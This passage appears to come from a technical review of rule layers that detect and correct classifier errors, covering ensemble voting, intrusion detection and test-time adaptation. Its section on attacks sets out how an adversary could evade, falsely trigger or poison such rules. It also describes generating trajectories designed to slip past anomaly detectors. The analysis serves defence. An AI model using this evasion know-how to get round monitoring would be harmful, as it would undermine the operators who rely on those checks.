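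The study was meant to recover lost recall, but it measures performance by F1 and accuracy, which give only indirect evidence about recall. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the gain came from finding more objects and how much from giving fewer wrong labels.

The strangest result is that a vote among the six detectors had an F1 of only 0.28 on MDS-A 1, although five of them individually scored between 0.55 and 0.57. The published figures for voting are also inconsistent. Accuracy here is the number of correct labels divided by the sum of correct labels, wrong labels and missed objects, which equals F1 / (2 − F1). The integer program's scores on MDS-A 1 fit this formula, with an F1 of 0.58 and an accuracy of 0.41. The vote's F1 of 0.28 should give an accuracy of 0.16, but the table lists 0.34, which would correspond to an F1 of 0.51.

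The researchers must therefore have calculated at least one of the two voting scores differently. On MDS-A 2, the vote and the integer program have the same accuracy, 0.22, but F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.37. Overall, though, the vote's mean accuracy was well below the integer program's, at 0.18 against 0.32.

### Stronger votes in the second study

In August 2026, Leiva, Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same benchmark. They replaced the DeTR detectors with ones based on vision transformers (ViTs), networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches, and computed the conditions for the error rules from embeddings. They also tested four ways of voting:

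- *Plurality* takes the most common class among the detectors that found the object and settles ties by confidence.
- *Plurality without a tie-break* is the same but does not use confidence to settle ties.
- *Quorum* gives a label only if more than half of the detectors, here at least four, found the object.
- *Strict* voting counts "no detection" as a vote, so an object that most detectors missed gets no label.

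If two of the six detectors find a pedestrian in heavy snow, plurality keeps the pedestrian, while quorum and strict voting discard it. Like detection rules, these two methods therefore avoid some errors but lower recall.

| Method | Mean F1 on the 15 sets |
|---|---|
| Average single detector | 0.48 |
| Best single detector | 0.55 |
| Quorum vote | 0.46 |
| Strict vote | 0.46 |
| Plurality vote without a tie-break | 0.63 |
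| Plurality vote | 0.64 |
| Integer program with tie-breaker | 0.63 |
| Heuristic search with tie-breaker | 0.64 |

Plurality scored 0.636 and the integer program 0.632. Rounded to two decimal places, the integer program was ahead of plurality on one test set, level on nine and behind on five. The heuristic search was never ahead. These differences are too small to matter in practice, and the researchers describe the methods as on par. In the closing discussion of the paper's supplement, however, they refer to "strong clean-data wins" on MDS-A, which is true only in comparison with single detectors and the two stricter votes.

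In the second study, combining six frozen detectors again beat the best of them, by about 8 points of F1, with a different network design and different error rules. But a plurality vote achieved the same gain without error rules, a logic program or a solver. The gain therefore supports using several models, but is not evidence for choosing among them by abduction. The first study's claim to outperform "standard ensemble baselines" depended on its weak vote, which was 0.15 below the average detector. In the second study, even strict voting came within 0.02 of the average detector.

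Abduction might still beat a good vote with the DeTR detectors, because they were less accurate and may have disagreed more. Running the four voting methods on the detectors' stored outputs would test this. Leiva, Ma and colleagues now argue for abduction mainly by citing its results when an attacker manipulates some of the detectors' labels.

When several detectors vote, the others often outweigh one detector's wrong label, so an error rule helps only when it removes a label that would otherwise have won. *Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems* (2026) addresses this problem without symbolic rules. It trains a separate "rejecter" for each model to predict whether the model's current label is correct, using the model's scores, the other models' labels and recent changes in the model's own label. Training has two stages because a good rejection should improve the ensemble's result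 as well as identify an individual error. EDCR learns its rules for one model at a time, so its training does not favor rules that catch the errors the other models cannot outweigh.

### Settings chosen by looking at the results

The scores in the first study depend on δ and, through the error rules, on ε. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues tried 11 values of δ from 0.01 to 1 and varied ε over the same range. They report that the integer program did best on MDS-A 1 with δ between 0.1 and 0.3 and ε between 0.1 and 0.5. They refer to "chosen optimal" values of δ when discussing the main results, but do not name a separate validation set for choosing them.

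If the published scores are the best over this grid, they are somewhat too high, because trying up to 121 combinations of settings gives the method many chances to do well on the test set by luck. The single detectors and the vote had no such settings. The size of the effect is unknown, though it is probably modest if F1 hardly changes within the good range. But the lead over the best single detector was also small, at 0.01 on MDS-A 1 and 0.02 on MDS-A 3.

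A user in a new environment has no correct labels and so cannot search for the best values of δ and ε. The user could instead choose them on labelled pictures from a different kind of weather and keep them fixed. The researchers could have simulated this by choosing the values on some of their 15 test sets and reporting results on the others.

In the sensitivity tests on MDS-A 1, the results of the heuristic search level off once δ exceeds about 0.2, roughly the highest rate of contradiction among the detectors' labels. Beyond that point no group of labels can exceed the limit, so the search accepts every model for every class and always picks the value of ε that removes the fewest labels. The final labels then depend mostly on the tie-breaker, which takes the most confident label for each object. None of the ten methods in the second study uses the tie-breaker alone, although that would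 be a simple and informative comparison.

### Boxes that match no real object

Before comparing the methods on the drone images, Leiva, Ma and colleagues used the ground-truth labels to delete "ghost detections", their name for boxes that match no real object. They also used the objects' true positions to decide which boxes from different detectors marked the same object. A deployed system could match the boxes by comparing them with one another, but it would make some mistakes.

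Deleting the ghost boxes can change which method looks best. Suppose that a picture collection contains 100 objects. The best detector labels 60 of them correctly and draws 20 ghost boxes. Together, six such detectors label 75 objects correctly, but if their ghost boxes are all in different places, there are 120 of them. (The numbers are invented, and no real object receives a wrong class.)

| | F1 without ghost boxes | F1 with ghost boxes |
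|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All six combined | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The combination scores 0.11 higher when the ghost boxes are deleted, but 0.16 lower when they are included. Plurality voting is vulnerable to ghost boxes because a single detector can create a label. Abduction is also vulnerable because it seeks as many labels as possible, but its error rules might remove some ghost boxes that a plurality vote would keep, so deleting the boxes may have hidden an advantage of the rules. A quorum would remove most ghost boxes, so it might also do much better in real use than its score of 0.46 suggests.

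One test in the study counts ghost boxes in 500 aerial pictures of road traffic from the DroneVehicle dataset, half in colour and half in infrared, using one detector for each type.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour detector | 0.841 | 0.514 | 0.638 |
| Infrared detector | 0.871 | 0.558 | 0.680 |
| Plurality vote | 0.785 | 0.588 | 0.672 |
| Quorum vote | 0.962 | 0.484 | 0.644 |
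| Integer program or heuristic search | 0.792 | 0.584 | 0.672 |

Abduction raised recall here by 2.6 points over the infrared detector, but it lowered precision by 7.9 points and F1 slightly. The quorum vote raised precision and lowered recall. Since the two detectors almost never gave the same object different classes, the abduction step had almost no contradictions to resolve and tied with the plurality vote. Two detectors trained on the same scenes are a hard case for any combination method, so this result does not show how six detectors that differ more from each other would perform with their ghost boxes included.

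A comparison should also include a single detector with a lower confidence threshold. The ViT detectors returned only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.7. Lowering that threshold would find more objects without the extra computation of running five other networks, though it would again reduce precision somewhat.

### Running time and the best possible score

Leiva, Ma and colleagues timed the abduction step on a server without a graphics processor. Each of the 15 test scenarios contained about 1,300 to 6,700 detected objects.

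| Method | Time per scenario | Time per object |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic search | 1.9 to 19.7 seconds | 1.4 to 3.0 milliseconds |
| Integer program | 264 to 349 seconds | about 210 milliseconds in the smallest scenario |

The integer program spent most of its time starting the solver, so its total time hardly grew with the number of objects, and its time per object fell as the scenarios got larger. The paper gives 5 milliseconds per object for the largest scenario, but this is probably a misprint for 50, because at least 264 seconds for 6,700 objects is at least about 40 milliseconds each.

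The original MDS-A pictures contain about 12 objects each, so the heuristic search would take less than 40 milliseconds per picture, plus the time to run six detectors. That might be fast enough for live video. The integer program is better suited to recorded pictures, but its mean F1 without an attack was no higher than the heuristic search's in the second study, which gives little reason to accept its longer running time.

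A better combination method could bring only limited further gains. The researchers calculated the performance of an *oracle*, an imaginary selector that always picks the right label if any detector has produced it. Its recall is the share of real objects that at least one detector labelled correctly. For example, if that share is 70 of 100 objects, no selection method can have a recall above 0.70. Even with no wrong labels, its F1 could not exceed about 0.82.

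On the drone pictures, plurality voting and both abductive methods came close to this ceiling, while the quorum and strict votes stayed far below it. So most of the objects that these three methods mislabelled or missed were ones that none of the six detectors had labelled correctly. To find those objects, a user would have to add a detector that recognises them or change one of the existing six.

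## Security uses and attacks on the rule layer

The errors discussed so far came from weather, unfamiliar places and missing classes. In security work, an attacker may also cause errors on purpose, and may target the rules as well as the classifier. US military and intelligence agencies fund much of the research on EDCR, but the published tests of its rules use public or simulated data.

### The movement-analysis platform for HAYSTAC

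Xi and colleagues developed EDCR for HAYSTAC (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization), an IARPA programme. According to *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023), a news release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the programme aims to model normal movement around the world and raise alerts when worrying anomalies appear. Teams compete on simulated populations, with some inserting artificial journeys and others trying to find them. IARPA's fact sheet *HAYSTAC* (2025) lists two final targets, which are to find 80% of anomalous activity and to generate activity that is only 10% detectable.

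*Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (Bavikadi, Aditya and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group's platform generates such journeys. For each simulated person, the software receives past movements and a list of required visits. It learns rules about what would be unusual for that person, such as going straight from a school to a barn. It then searches the road network for a route that includes all the visits and breaks as few of these rules as possible.

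The researchers deployed this generator on a cloud system, where a government team tested it independently. The team hid 113 generated journeys among simulated ones in four places (Knoxville, Singapore, Los Angeles and San Francisco), and nine anomaly detectors from government contractors searched for them. In most cases the detectors found fewer than 40% of the artificial travellers, so the generator met the government's standard at that stage. The detectors were better at finding individual odd points along a route, probably because a cruder procedure had filled in the points between landmarks.

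EDCR has a different role on the platform. The first government tests used only one mode of transport, but later requirements included journeys whose mode was unknown. Xi and colleagues therefore designed a module that labels each journey "bus", "train" and so on before the generator learns its rules. They tested the module only on the public GeoLife tracks, so the independent results are evidence for the route generator but don't measure how well the error rules work.

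### Vehicles, aerial pictures and network traffic

The other security applications of EDCR are further from use. Kricheli and colleagues tested it on stored images of military vehicles, but not on a moving camera or in the field. The aerial studies used simulated drone images and 500 real colour and infrared images. Leiva, Ma and colleagues envisage missions to places that have no representative images, such as a region after a disaster.

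Rules suit network intrusion detection because new kinds of attack keep appearing and analysts need to know why an alert went off. Several recent systems combine neural networks with rules or decision trees, though they differ from a rule layer in important ways.

Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, come closest. They wanted to detect floods of traffic that overwhelm industrial control networks. A small recurrent network reads the last 16 traffic records, and a decision tree with at most five successive tests reads the latest one. The researchers train the two separately and combine their scores:

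`hybrid score = a × network score + (1 − a) × tree score`

If a is 0.4, a network score of 0.3 and a tree score of 0.9 give a hybrid score of 0.66. The system raises an alert if the hybrid score exceeds a threshold. The researchers choose a and the threshold on separate data, to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms within a fixed limit.

With false alarms limited to 1%, the hybrid missed 0.08% of attacks on one public dataset, compared with 0.26% for the network and 0.17% for the tree. When the test data came from a separate day with mostly unfamiliar attack families, the network's false alarms far exceeded that limit and the hybrid relied on the tree alone. This is some evidence that simple rules can keep working under a shift that makes a network fail. But a larger, unrestricted tree was more accurate than the hybrid on two of the three datasets, and duplicated records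 made the third too easy to be informative.

The researchers also ran the detector on a Siemens industrial gateway, where each decision took 2.9 milliseconds. They attacked it with six kinds of flood, but the machines exchanging the traffic were software emulations.

Their analysis of the false-alarm budget also applies to EDCR. A threshold that uses the whole budget on the validation data will exceed it about half the time on new traffic, even if that traffic resembles the validation data. With 20,000 harmless samples and a budget of 1%, such a threshold allows 200 false alarms. Allowing only 176 would reduce the chance of exceeding the budget to 5%, if the samples were independent. DetRuleLearn's recall budget has no such safety margin.

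*DeepWeave* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) builds the rules into the detector. Software generates rules from traffic data, and the researchers remove by hand those that depend on quirks of a dataset. A logic program then combines the rules with a neural network's probabilities. A "coupling policy" specifies what happens when the rules and the network conflict. A strict policy can require both to agree, while a more selective one uses the rules only when the network is uncertain.

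With 50 labelled packets per attack class, this system raised the average F1 across classes from 0.632 to 0.924, compared with the network alone. The attack false-positive rate fell from 0.075 to 0.008. If this rate is the share of harmless packets that cause an alert, a million harmless packets would still cause 8,000 alerts. Because the network and the logic program are trained together, these gains do not show how much rules could improve a network that has already been trained.

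Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, tested an intrusion detector on new types of attack. A neural network compresses the contents of each packet into 12 numbers, and a large set of decision trees uses them to classify the packet. A second model then estimates whether the classification is wrong. The researchers left one type of attack out of training and measured how well this estimate separated it from familiar traffic.

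The best version of the error predictor had an AUROC of 0.745 on the first dataset and 0.938 on the second. A simple confidence score, the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable classes, reached 0.710 and 0.916. When each method could wrongly flag only 5% of familiar samples, the error predictor found only 14.5% of the unknown attacks on the first dataset, fewer than the 21.2% found by the confidence score. On the second dataset, the error predictor found 59% and the confidence score 43.5%.

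Malware researchers have used rules to track change over time. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) train decision trees on data from successive periods and compare the resulting rules. Large differences suggest that a malware family has changed. The method worked best with two-month periods and a comparison of how much weight the trees gave each feature. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) reports 92.08% accuracy in detecting such changes across six families, and its rules show which features changed. Neither study adds a rule layer to a neural network, but operators could use the same comparison as a warning that an EDCR rule needs replacing.

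The table separates the most realistic published test of each system from the question of whether it is a rule layer.

| System | Most realistic test | Readable rules around a fixed neural model? |
|---|---|---|
| HAYSTAC route generator | Independent government test with simulated people | No |
| EDCR for modes of travel | Public GPS tracks | Yes |
| EDCR for military vehicles | Stored pictures | Yes |
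| EDCR for aerial detectors | Simulated pictures and 500 real ones | Partly; the newest rules use opaque scores |
| Alemayehu and colleagues | Industrial gateway with emulated traffic | Partly; a separate tree shares the decision |
| Saad and colleagues | Stored traffic | No; the parts train together |
| Tran and colleagues | Stored traffic | No; the error predictor is opaque |

Only one system has passed an independent test, and it does not check a classifier's errors. None of the systems that do check them has a published result from operational use.

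### Making an attacker fool several classifiers at once

Rules may also defend a classifier against *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) adds classifiers for related properties, such as the sign's shape and contents, and connects them to the main model with logical rules.

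The rules come in two kinds. A *preventative* rule states something that must be true of a stop sign, for example that it is an octagon. A *permissive* rule states something that is enough to identify one, for example that the sign has the word "STOP" on it. Each rule has a weight learned from data, and the pipeline scores both possible answers:

`score(answer) = w1·[answer = main model's answer] + w2·[stop sign → octagon] + w3·[word "STOP" → stop sign]`

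Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true under the proposed answer and 0 otherwise. (The full formula also has a term for how common stop signs are.) The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score.

Suppose the weights are 1, 2 and 2, and an attacker has made the main model mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign. The other classifiers find no octagon and no word. "Stop sign" then scores 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and "not a stop sign" scores 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. The probability of a stop sign is e³ / (e³ + e⁴), or 0.27, so the pipeline corrects the mistake.

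If the attacker instead hides a real stop sign from the main model, the octagon rule cannot help. The rule requires stop signs to be octagons but allows other signs to be octagons too, so detecting an octagon adds the same amount to both scores. Only the permissive rule, based on the word "STOP", favours the right answer. A defence against both attacks therefore needs both kinds of rule.

Gürel and colleagues proved that such a pipeline beats the main model under certain conditions. The most important is that the classifiers' errors are independent given the true class, on both normal and attacked inputs. The extra classifiers must also give correct evidence at a higher rate (α) than false evidence (ε), even under attack. For the octagon detector, α is how often it reports "no octagon" when the sign is not a stop sign, and ε is how often it does so when it is a stop sign.

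In a simplified case with n rules of each kind, the theorem implies that the pipeline is right at least 1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²) of the time. With ten rules of each kind and a difference of 0.5 between α and ε, that is at least 92%. With a difference of 0.2, the guarantee drops to 33%, which is worse than guessing between two answers. (The published corollary has 2n in place of n, which is too optimistic. For 100 rules of each kind with α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4, it promises 99.97%, but a majority vote would be right about 99.8% of the time.)

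Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A sticker that covers the middle of a sign can both hide the word and confuse the main model. If the extra classifiers are neural networks trained on the same pictures, one alteration may also fool several of them. Mixing neural networks with older techniques, such as an edge detector for the octagon, makes a shared weakness less likely.

Under physical attacks on stop signs, accuracy rose from 5% for an ordinary network to 87.5% for the pipeline, and accuracy on unaltered signs stayed at 100%. The published stop-sign percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests only about 40 test pictures. Against small changes spread over the whole picture, accuracy rose from 43% to 72% at a moderate strength and from 4% to 26% at the highest. Some of these attacks used full knowledge of the main model but not of the extra classifiers. Others used a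 copy of the whole pipeline, trained on the pipeline's outputs. An attacker with full knowledge of every part would be a harder test.

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this gap with *certified* accuracy, the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly after any change up to a given size. The proof covers the whole pipeline, so an attacker cannot get round it by studying the rules. To fool the pipeline, an attacker must change several classifiers' outputs while keeping them logically consistent. For example, an attacker who makes the main model label a panda "dolphin" should also make the panda no longer appear furry to the other classifiers.

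Certified accuracy rose from 36.0% to 61.8% on animal pictures and from 22.6% to 54.5% on malicious PDF files, but only from 83.3% to 84.4% on German traffic signs, so the benefit depends heavily on the task. The guarantee covers only changes up to a chosen size, and it requires running the system on many noisy copies of each input. *COLEP* (2024) extends the idea to conformal prediction, so that the rate conformal prediction guarantees also holds under attack.

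### Half the detectors under attack

Gürel and colleagues use knowledge about objects to expose an attack. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* tests whether disagreement among several detectors can also expose one, using learned error rules and a search for a consistent set of labels. The simulated attack on the six drone-image detectors selects each object with probability p, then changes three randomly chosen detectors' labels for that object to the same wrong class. It is designed to defeat plurality voting. If two of the other three detectors label a vehicle correctly and the third misses it, the wrong label wins by three votes to two.

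The table gives the mean F1 over 15 test sets, each attacked three times with different random choices.

| Method | No attack | 20% of objects attacked | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Plurality vote | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Plurality vote without a tie-break | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
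| Abduction, integer program | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Abduction, heuristic search | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

At p = 0.9, the integer program's F1 was 0.42 and the plurality vote's was 0.35. The integer program had lost a third of its F1 at that point, although the paper's main text describes it as having "barely moved". Its lead over the vote was negligible until the attacker controlled half the detectors on about half of all objects. The much faster heuristic search never led the vote by more than about 0.02.

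The second test used the two detectors for colour and infrared pictures of traffic. For each selected object, the attack replaced one detector's label with a random wrong one. At p = 0.9, the heuristic search had an F1 of 0.410 and the integer program 0.395, against 0.376 for the plurality vote and 0.367 for the best single detector. Without an attack, abduction and the plurality vote had scored the same. A vote without a tie-break fell to 0.16, because two detectors that disagree always produce a tie.

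The simulated attack probably favours the error rules, because the researchers changed the labels directly and, as far as the paper describes, left the embeddings alone. A vehicle relabelled "nature" would keep its vehicle embedding, far from the prototypes for "nature", so the rule could flag it. Leiva, Ma and colleagues say the rules caught the changed labels this way in the two-detector test. But an attacker who alters a picture cannot change only the label. These detectors compute the label from the embedding, so altering a picture to produce the label "nature" also moves the embedding, possibly close to real examples of that class.

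It is also unclear whether the rules or the abduction step produced the result. A plurality vote among only the labels that pass the error rules would separate their effects, but the ten methods compared do not include one. The researchers learned the rules from clean data, and the attacker did not adapt the attack to avoid them. In the test with six detectors, the researchers also deleted all boxes that matched no real object, so the attacker could not have gained anything by adding false objects.

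### How an attacker could target the rules

Zhang and colleagues note that stronger, adapted attacks have beaten most defences that lack a proof. No published study has tested such attacks on EDCR, but its structure suggests three targets.

An attacker could evade a rule by avoiding the conditions that trigger it. If a rule rejects "bus" when the speed exceeds 120 kilometres an hour, a false track that never goes above 115 will pass. For rules based on two levels of labels, the attacker would have to make the coarse and fine labels wrong but consistent with each other. For rules based on embeddings, the attacker would look for an input that gets the wrong label and lies close to that class's prototypes. This is harder than changing the label alone, but nobody has measured how much harder.

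An attacker can instead trigger false alarms. In the first section's example, the base model labels 80 bus journeys correctly. If GPS interference makes 40 of those tracks seem to jump forward, the speed rule erases 40 correct labels and recall falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Where a person reviews each flag, false alarms waste time, and Alemayehu and colleagues warn that operators may come to ignore alerts altogether. In the language-model version, false alarms could increase the bill for queries to the stronger model.

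Which of these attacks is easier depends on how the system combines the neural network and the rules. If an alert requires both the neural network and a rule to detect an intrusion, an intruder only has to evade one of them. If either can raise an alert alone, the intruder must evade both, but causing false alarms becomes easier. An error-detection rule that can remove the label "attack" is especially risky, because an intruder who triggers it can suppress a correct alert.

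The third target is the data from which the algorithm learns its rules. Xi and colleagues allow this data to include labelled samples collected during operation, which an outsider might be able to influence. In the earlier "drive" example, the bus-stop condition flagged 24 errors and 6 correct labels, and the budget allowed the rule to erase up to 9 correct labels. If an attacker gets 4 of those 24 errors recorded as real car journeys, the condition appears to flag 10 correct labels, which exceeds the budget. DetRuleLearn would then leave it out, and the finished rule would catch 30 of the 50 real errors instead of 36. The damage is limited here because another condition catches many of the same errors.

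Corrupted correction rules are more dangerous than corrupted detection rules because they can assign a label the attacker chooses. The closest published evidence is Kricheli and colleagues' test with incorrect labels, in which error detection declined only gradually. A deliberate attack could do more damage with fewer changes, because an attacker would choose the labels that matter most.

### Who gains from readable rules

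People can inspect readable rules for flaws. Alemayehu and colleagues converted their tree's thresholds into physical units and found that the tree relied on one feature that was probably an artefact of the dataset. Saad and colleagues removed suspicious rules after reading them. An auditor could catch a poisoned correction rule in the same way, such as one that relabels slow tracks with many stops as "train". Poisoning is much harder to spot in a random forest's error score.

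An attacker who obtains the rules knows which limits to stay within. Keeping the rules secret gives only limited protection, because someone who can submit tracks and see which ones the system rejects can work out the limits. By halving the range each time, they can find a speed limit between 0 and 300 kilometres an hour to within 1 kilometre an hour in about nine attempts. Gürel and colleagues' attacks through a copied pipeline show that opaque systems have the same weakness.

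In *Trusting AI to Do the Hard Stuff* (Stirling, 2025), Paulo Shakarian said that security teams cannot anticipate every attack and proposed that AI systems monitor themselves and flag unusual behaviour. A rule layer can flag only behaviour that its conditions cover, and an attacker who knows the conditions will try to avoid triggering them. The best conditions are therefore ones that an attacker can avoid only by weakening the attack. For example, a rule that counts unfinished connection requests per second is easy to read and evade, but an intruder who stays below its limit sends a weaker flood. With a cut-off on an embedding distance, the attacker may be able to evade the rule by changing the embedding without giving up anything the attack needs.

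## Rule layers compared with retraining and test-time adaptation

A rule layer is one of several ways to respond when a classifier makes more mistakes in a new environment. An engineer can also add a *non-symbolic corrector*, a small statistical model that accepts or rejects the base model's outputs without logical rules. *Test-time adaptation* updates the network on unlabelled incoming data while it is in use. *Fine-tuning* continues the network's training on labelled examples from the new environment, and full retraining starts the training over.

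| | Rule layer | Non-symbolic corrector | Test-time adaptation | Fine-tuning or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Only the checks on outputs | Only the checks on outputs | Usually a few of the weights | Some or all of the weights |
| Labels | Old ones are enough to start | New ones, from a few dozen | None for the updates, some for choosing settings | New ones |
| Access | Outputs, and embeddings for some conditions | Scores or embeddings | Weights | Weights |
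| Cost in use | Small, unless conditions need other networks | Very small | About 2 to 8 times the normal running time | None beyond the network itself |
| Can it add a class? | Yes, with examples | No | No | Yes, with examples |
| Risk on old data | Loses some correct labels | Loses some correct labels | Can forget or collapse | Can forget |
| Audit | Read and test each rule | Test its error rates | Retest during use | Retest after each update |

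Access to the model often determines which method a user can choose. Someone who rents a model and receives only its predicted labels cannot adapt it during use, and can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that service. Labeled data from the new environment matters almost as much. A rule learner can use the base model's training data instead, as it did in most EDCR studies, but then the user has to assume that the same conditions indicate errors in the new environment.

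The running cost of a rule layer depends on its conditions. Checking a speed limit takes almost no time, but a condition that needs a second network as large as the base model roughly doubles the computation for every input. Fine-tuning has a large initial cost and adds nothing afterwards. If a fine-tuning run takes as much computing as labelling 3 million GPS tracks, it becomes cheaper than the second network after 3 million tracks. (The figure is invented.)

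### How test-time adaptation works

Most methods of test-time adaptation try to make the network's predictions more decisive. They measure indecision by *entropy*, which is high when the network spreads its probabilities evenly over the classes:

entropy = −Σ_k p_k × ln(p_k)

Probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for "bike", "bus" and "train" give an entropy of 0.90. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 give 0.61. A typical method works as follows:

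1. The network labels a batch of inputs, for example 64 images.
2. The software calculates the entropy of each prediction. Some methods ignore the predictions with the highest entropy, because these are more often wrong.
3. It works out which small change to certain weights would lower the average entropy. These are usually the scale and offset values in the *normalisation layers*, which keep the network's internal signals within a standard range.
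4. It makes that change and uses the updated network for the next batch.

*GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) writes one round as

θ_t ← Adapt(θ_{t−1}, X_t; L)

where θ_t stands for the weights after batch t, X_t for the unlabelled batch, and L for the quantity to reduce, such as entropy.

No step checks whether the labels are right. The update helps if the track in the example was a bike journey, but it makes the network more confident in its mistake if the track was a bus journey. If the track was a walk and the network has no "walk" class, the update would push the network towards a more confident "bike" or "bus". Adaptation can therefore help with snow or a new camera, but it cannot add a class, and it may weaken a confidence threshold that would have rejected inputs from a new class.

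In test-time adaptation, errors in early updates can also spread to later ones and cause a large drop in performance, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). *GoTTA be Diverse* adds that repetitive batches and unbalanced classes make this worse. For example, if a camera records only buses for an hour, the network can lower the entropy of its predictions by classifying everything as a bus. A bad detection rule also does damage, but it keeps making the same kind of mistake instead of getting worse over time.

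Some methods leave the weights unchanged. *GATE* (2026) keeps an image-and-text network frozen, estimates the typical embedding of each class from unlabelled new images, and combines these estimates with information the network derives from written descriptions of the classes. It needs two passes through the images, so it suits a stored collection better than a live stream.

### Results on mixed shifts

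A deployed network may receive blurred, snowy and ordinary images in the same batch, and these can require conflicting changes to the weights. To handle this, *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives each normalisation layer several alternative sets of values, and a small router chooses one set for each image.

The researchers tested it on variants of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The "distorted" images have 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. The "broad mixture" adds drawings, artistic renderings and photographs that classifiers often get wrong. The last test also includes ordinary ImageNet photographs, to check whether the network still recognises familiar data. The table gives percentage accuracy for a standard vision transformer, and running time relative to the same network without adaptation.

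| Method | Distorted | Broad mixture | Broad mixture with familiar images | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 1.0 |
| Tent (2021) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 62.3 | 2.3 |
| CoTTA (2022) | 60.5 | 59.7 | 59.3 | 8.0 |
| MGTTA (2025) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 64.4 | 2.3 |
| MoETTA (2025) | 67.2 | 65.1 | 66.2 | 2.5 |

MoETTA gained between 10 and 12 points from updates that use no labels. Tent, a simple early method, achieved more than 60% of each of these gains by changing only about 40,000 of the network's 86 million parameters. No EDCR study has reported results on these images, so the two approaches cannot be ranked from these figures. The EDCR tasks are also quite different, as the tests that involved a shift had four or five classes of object or journey.

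The results depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Tent reached 63.1% accuracy on the distorted images with a rate of 0.0005 but only 53.6% with 0.001, which is worse than the network without adaptation. BECoTTA dropped from 61.6% to 46.2% when its rate doubled. Fan and colleagues chose the rates for the competing methods by measuring accuracy on the distorted images. This requires correct labels, so a user who has none for a new environment cannot choose the rate this way.

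Adaptation can also make a network far less accurate. On the mixture with familiar images, the EATA method reached 63.2% with the smaller network but only 1.4% with a larger one, which scored 61.2% without adaptation. An operator who watched only the network's confidence might not notice this failure, because a network can become very confident while almost always being wrong.

The last test is not very sensitive to forgetting, because the 50,000 familiar photographs make up only about 6% of the images. Comparing the two mixtures suggests that accuracy on the familiar photographs was roughly 85% without adaptation, 84% with Tent and 83% with MoETTA. These estimates assume that adding familiar photographs did not change accuracy on the others, and they could be off by a point or two. The loss seems small here, but the network also saw familiar photographs throughout the test, which may have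 reduced forgetting.

Test-time adaptation is riskier over long periods without familiar data. *AcTTA* (2026) warns that updates accumulate and cannot be reversed, so performance can drop sharply when conditions become closer to the training data again. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) followed Tent through a long series of gradually changing images and found that a network that forgets its original data also gets worse at adapting to new data. The study's remedy is to put all the changes in an added layer, which makes them easier to undo. Like a rule layer, this leaves the original network intact.

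Test-time adaptation and rules can be used together if the rules still match the network's errors. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* suggests that the abduction step could combine labels from a network that trains itself during use with labels from other models. However, the error rules for such a network describe the mistakes it made before the updates. If adaptation removes those mistakes and creates others, the rules will erase correct labels and miss the new errors.

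### Correctors with a stated guarantee

A group at the University of Leicester and King's College London has developed correctors that, like EDCR's detection rules, leave the classifier frozen. Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, describe one that works in four steps:

1. Collect labelled samples from the place where the classifier will work. They must not have played any part in its training.
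2. For each class, separate the labels that the classifier got right from those it got wrong.
3. Turn each sample's embedding into a single score, with low scores for likely errors.
4. Set a cut-off so that a chosen share of the errors, Δ, falls at or below it. In use, reject every label of that class whose score is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose that Δ is 0.9 and that the samples contain 100 errors for a class. The cut-off then catches 90 of them, but it might catch fewer new errors, because those 100 may not be typical. Tyukin and colleagues proved that the chance of rejecting a new error is at least the largest value that this expression takes for any t between 0 and Δ:

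(Δ − t) × (1 − 2 × exp(−2mt²))

Here m is the number of errors in the samples, and t is a margin for chance variation in sampling. With Δ at 0.9, the guarantee is about 0.46 for 10 errors, 0.73 for 100 and 0.84 for 1,000. A similar formula gives an upper limit on how many correct labels the corrector will reject. Both formulas hold whatever the shape of the data, but only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled samples, so the engineer needs new samples after another shift.

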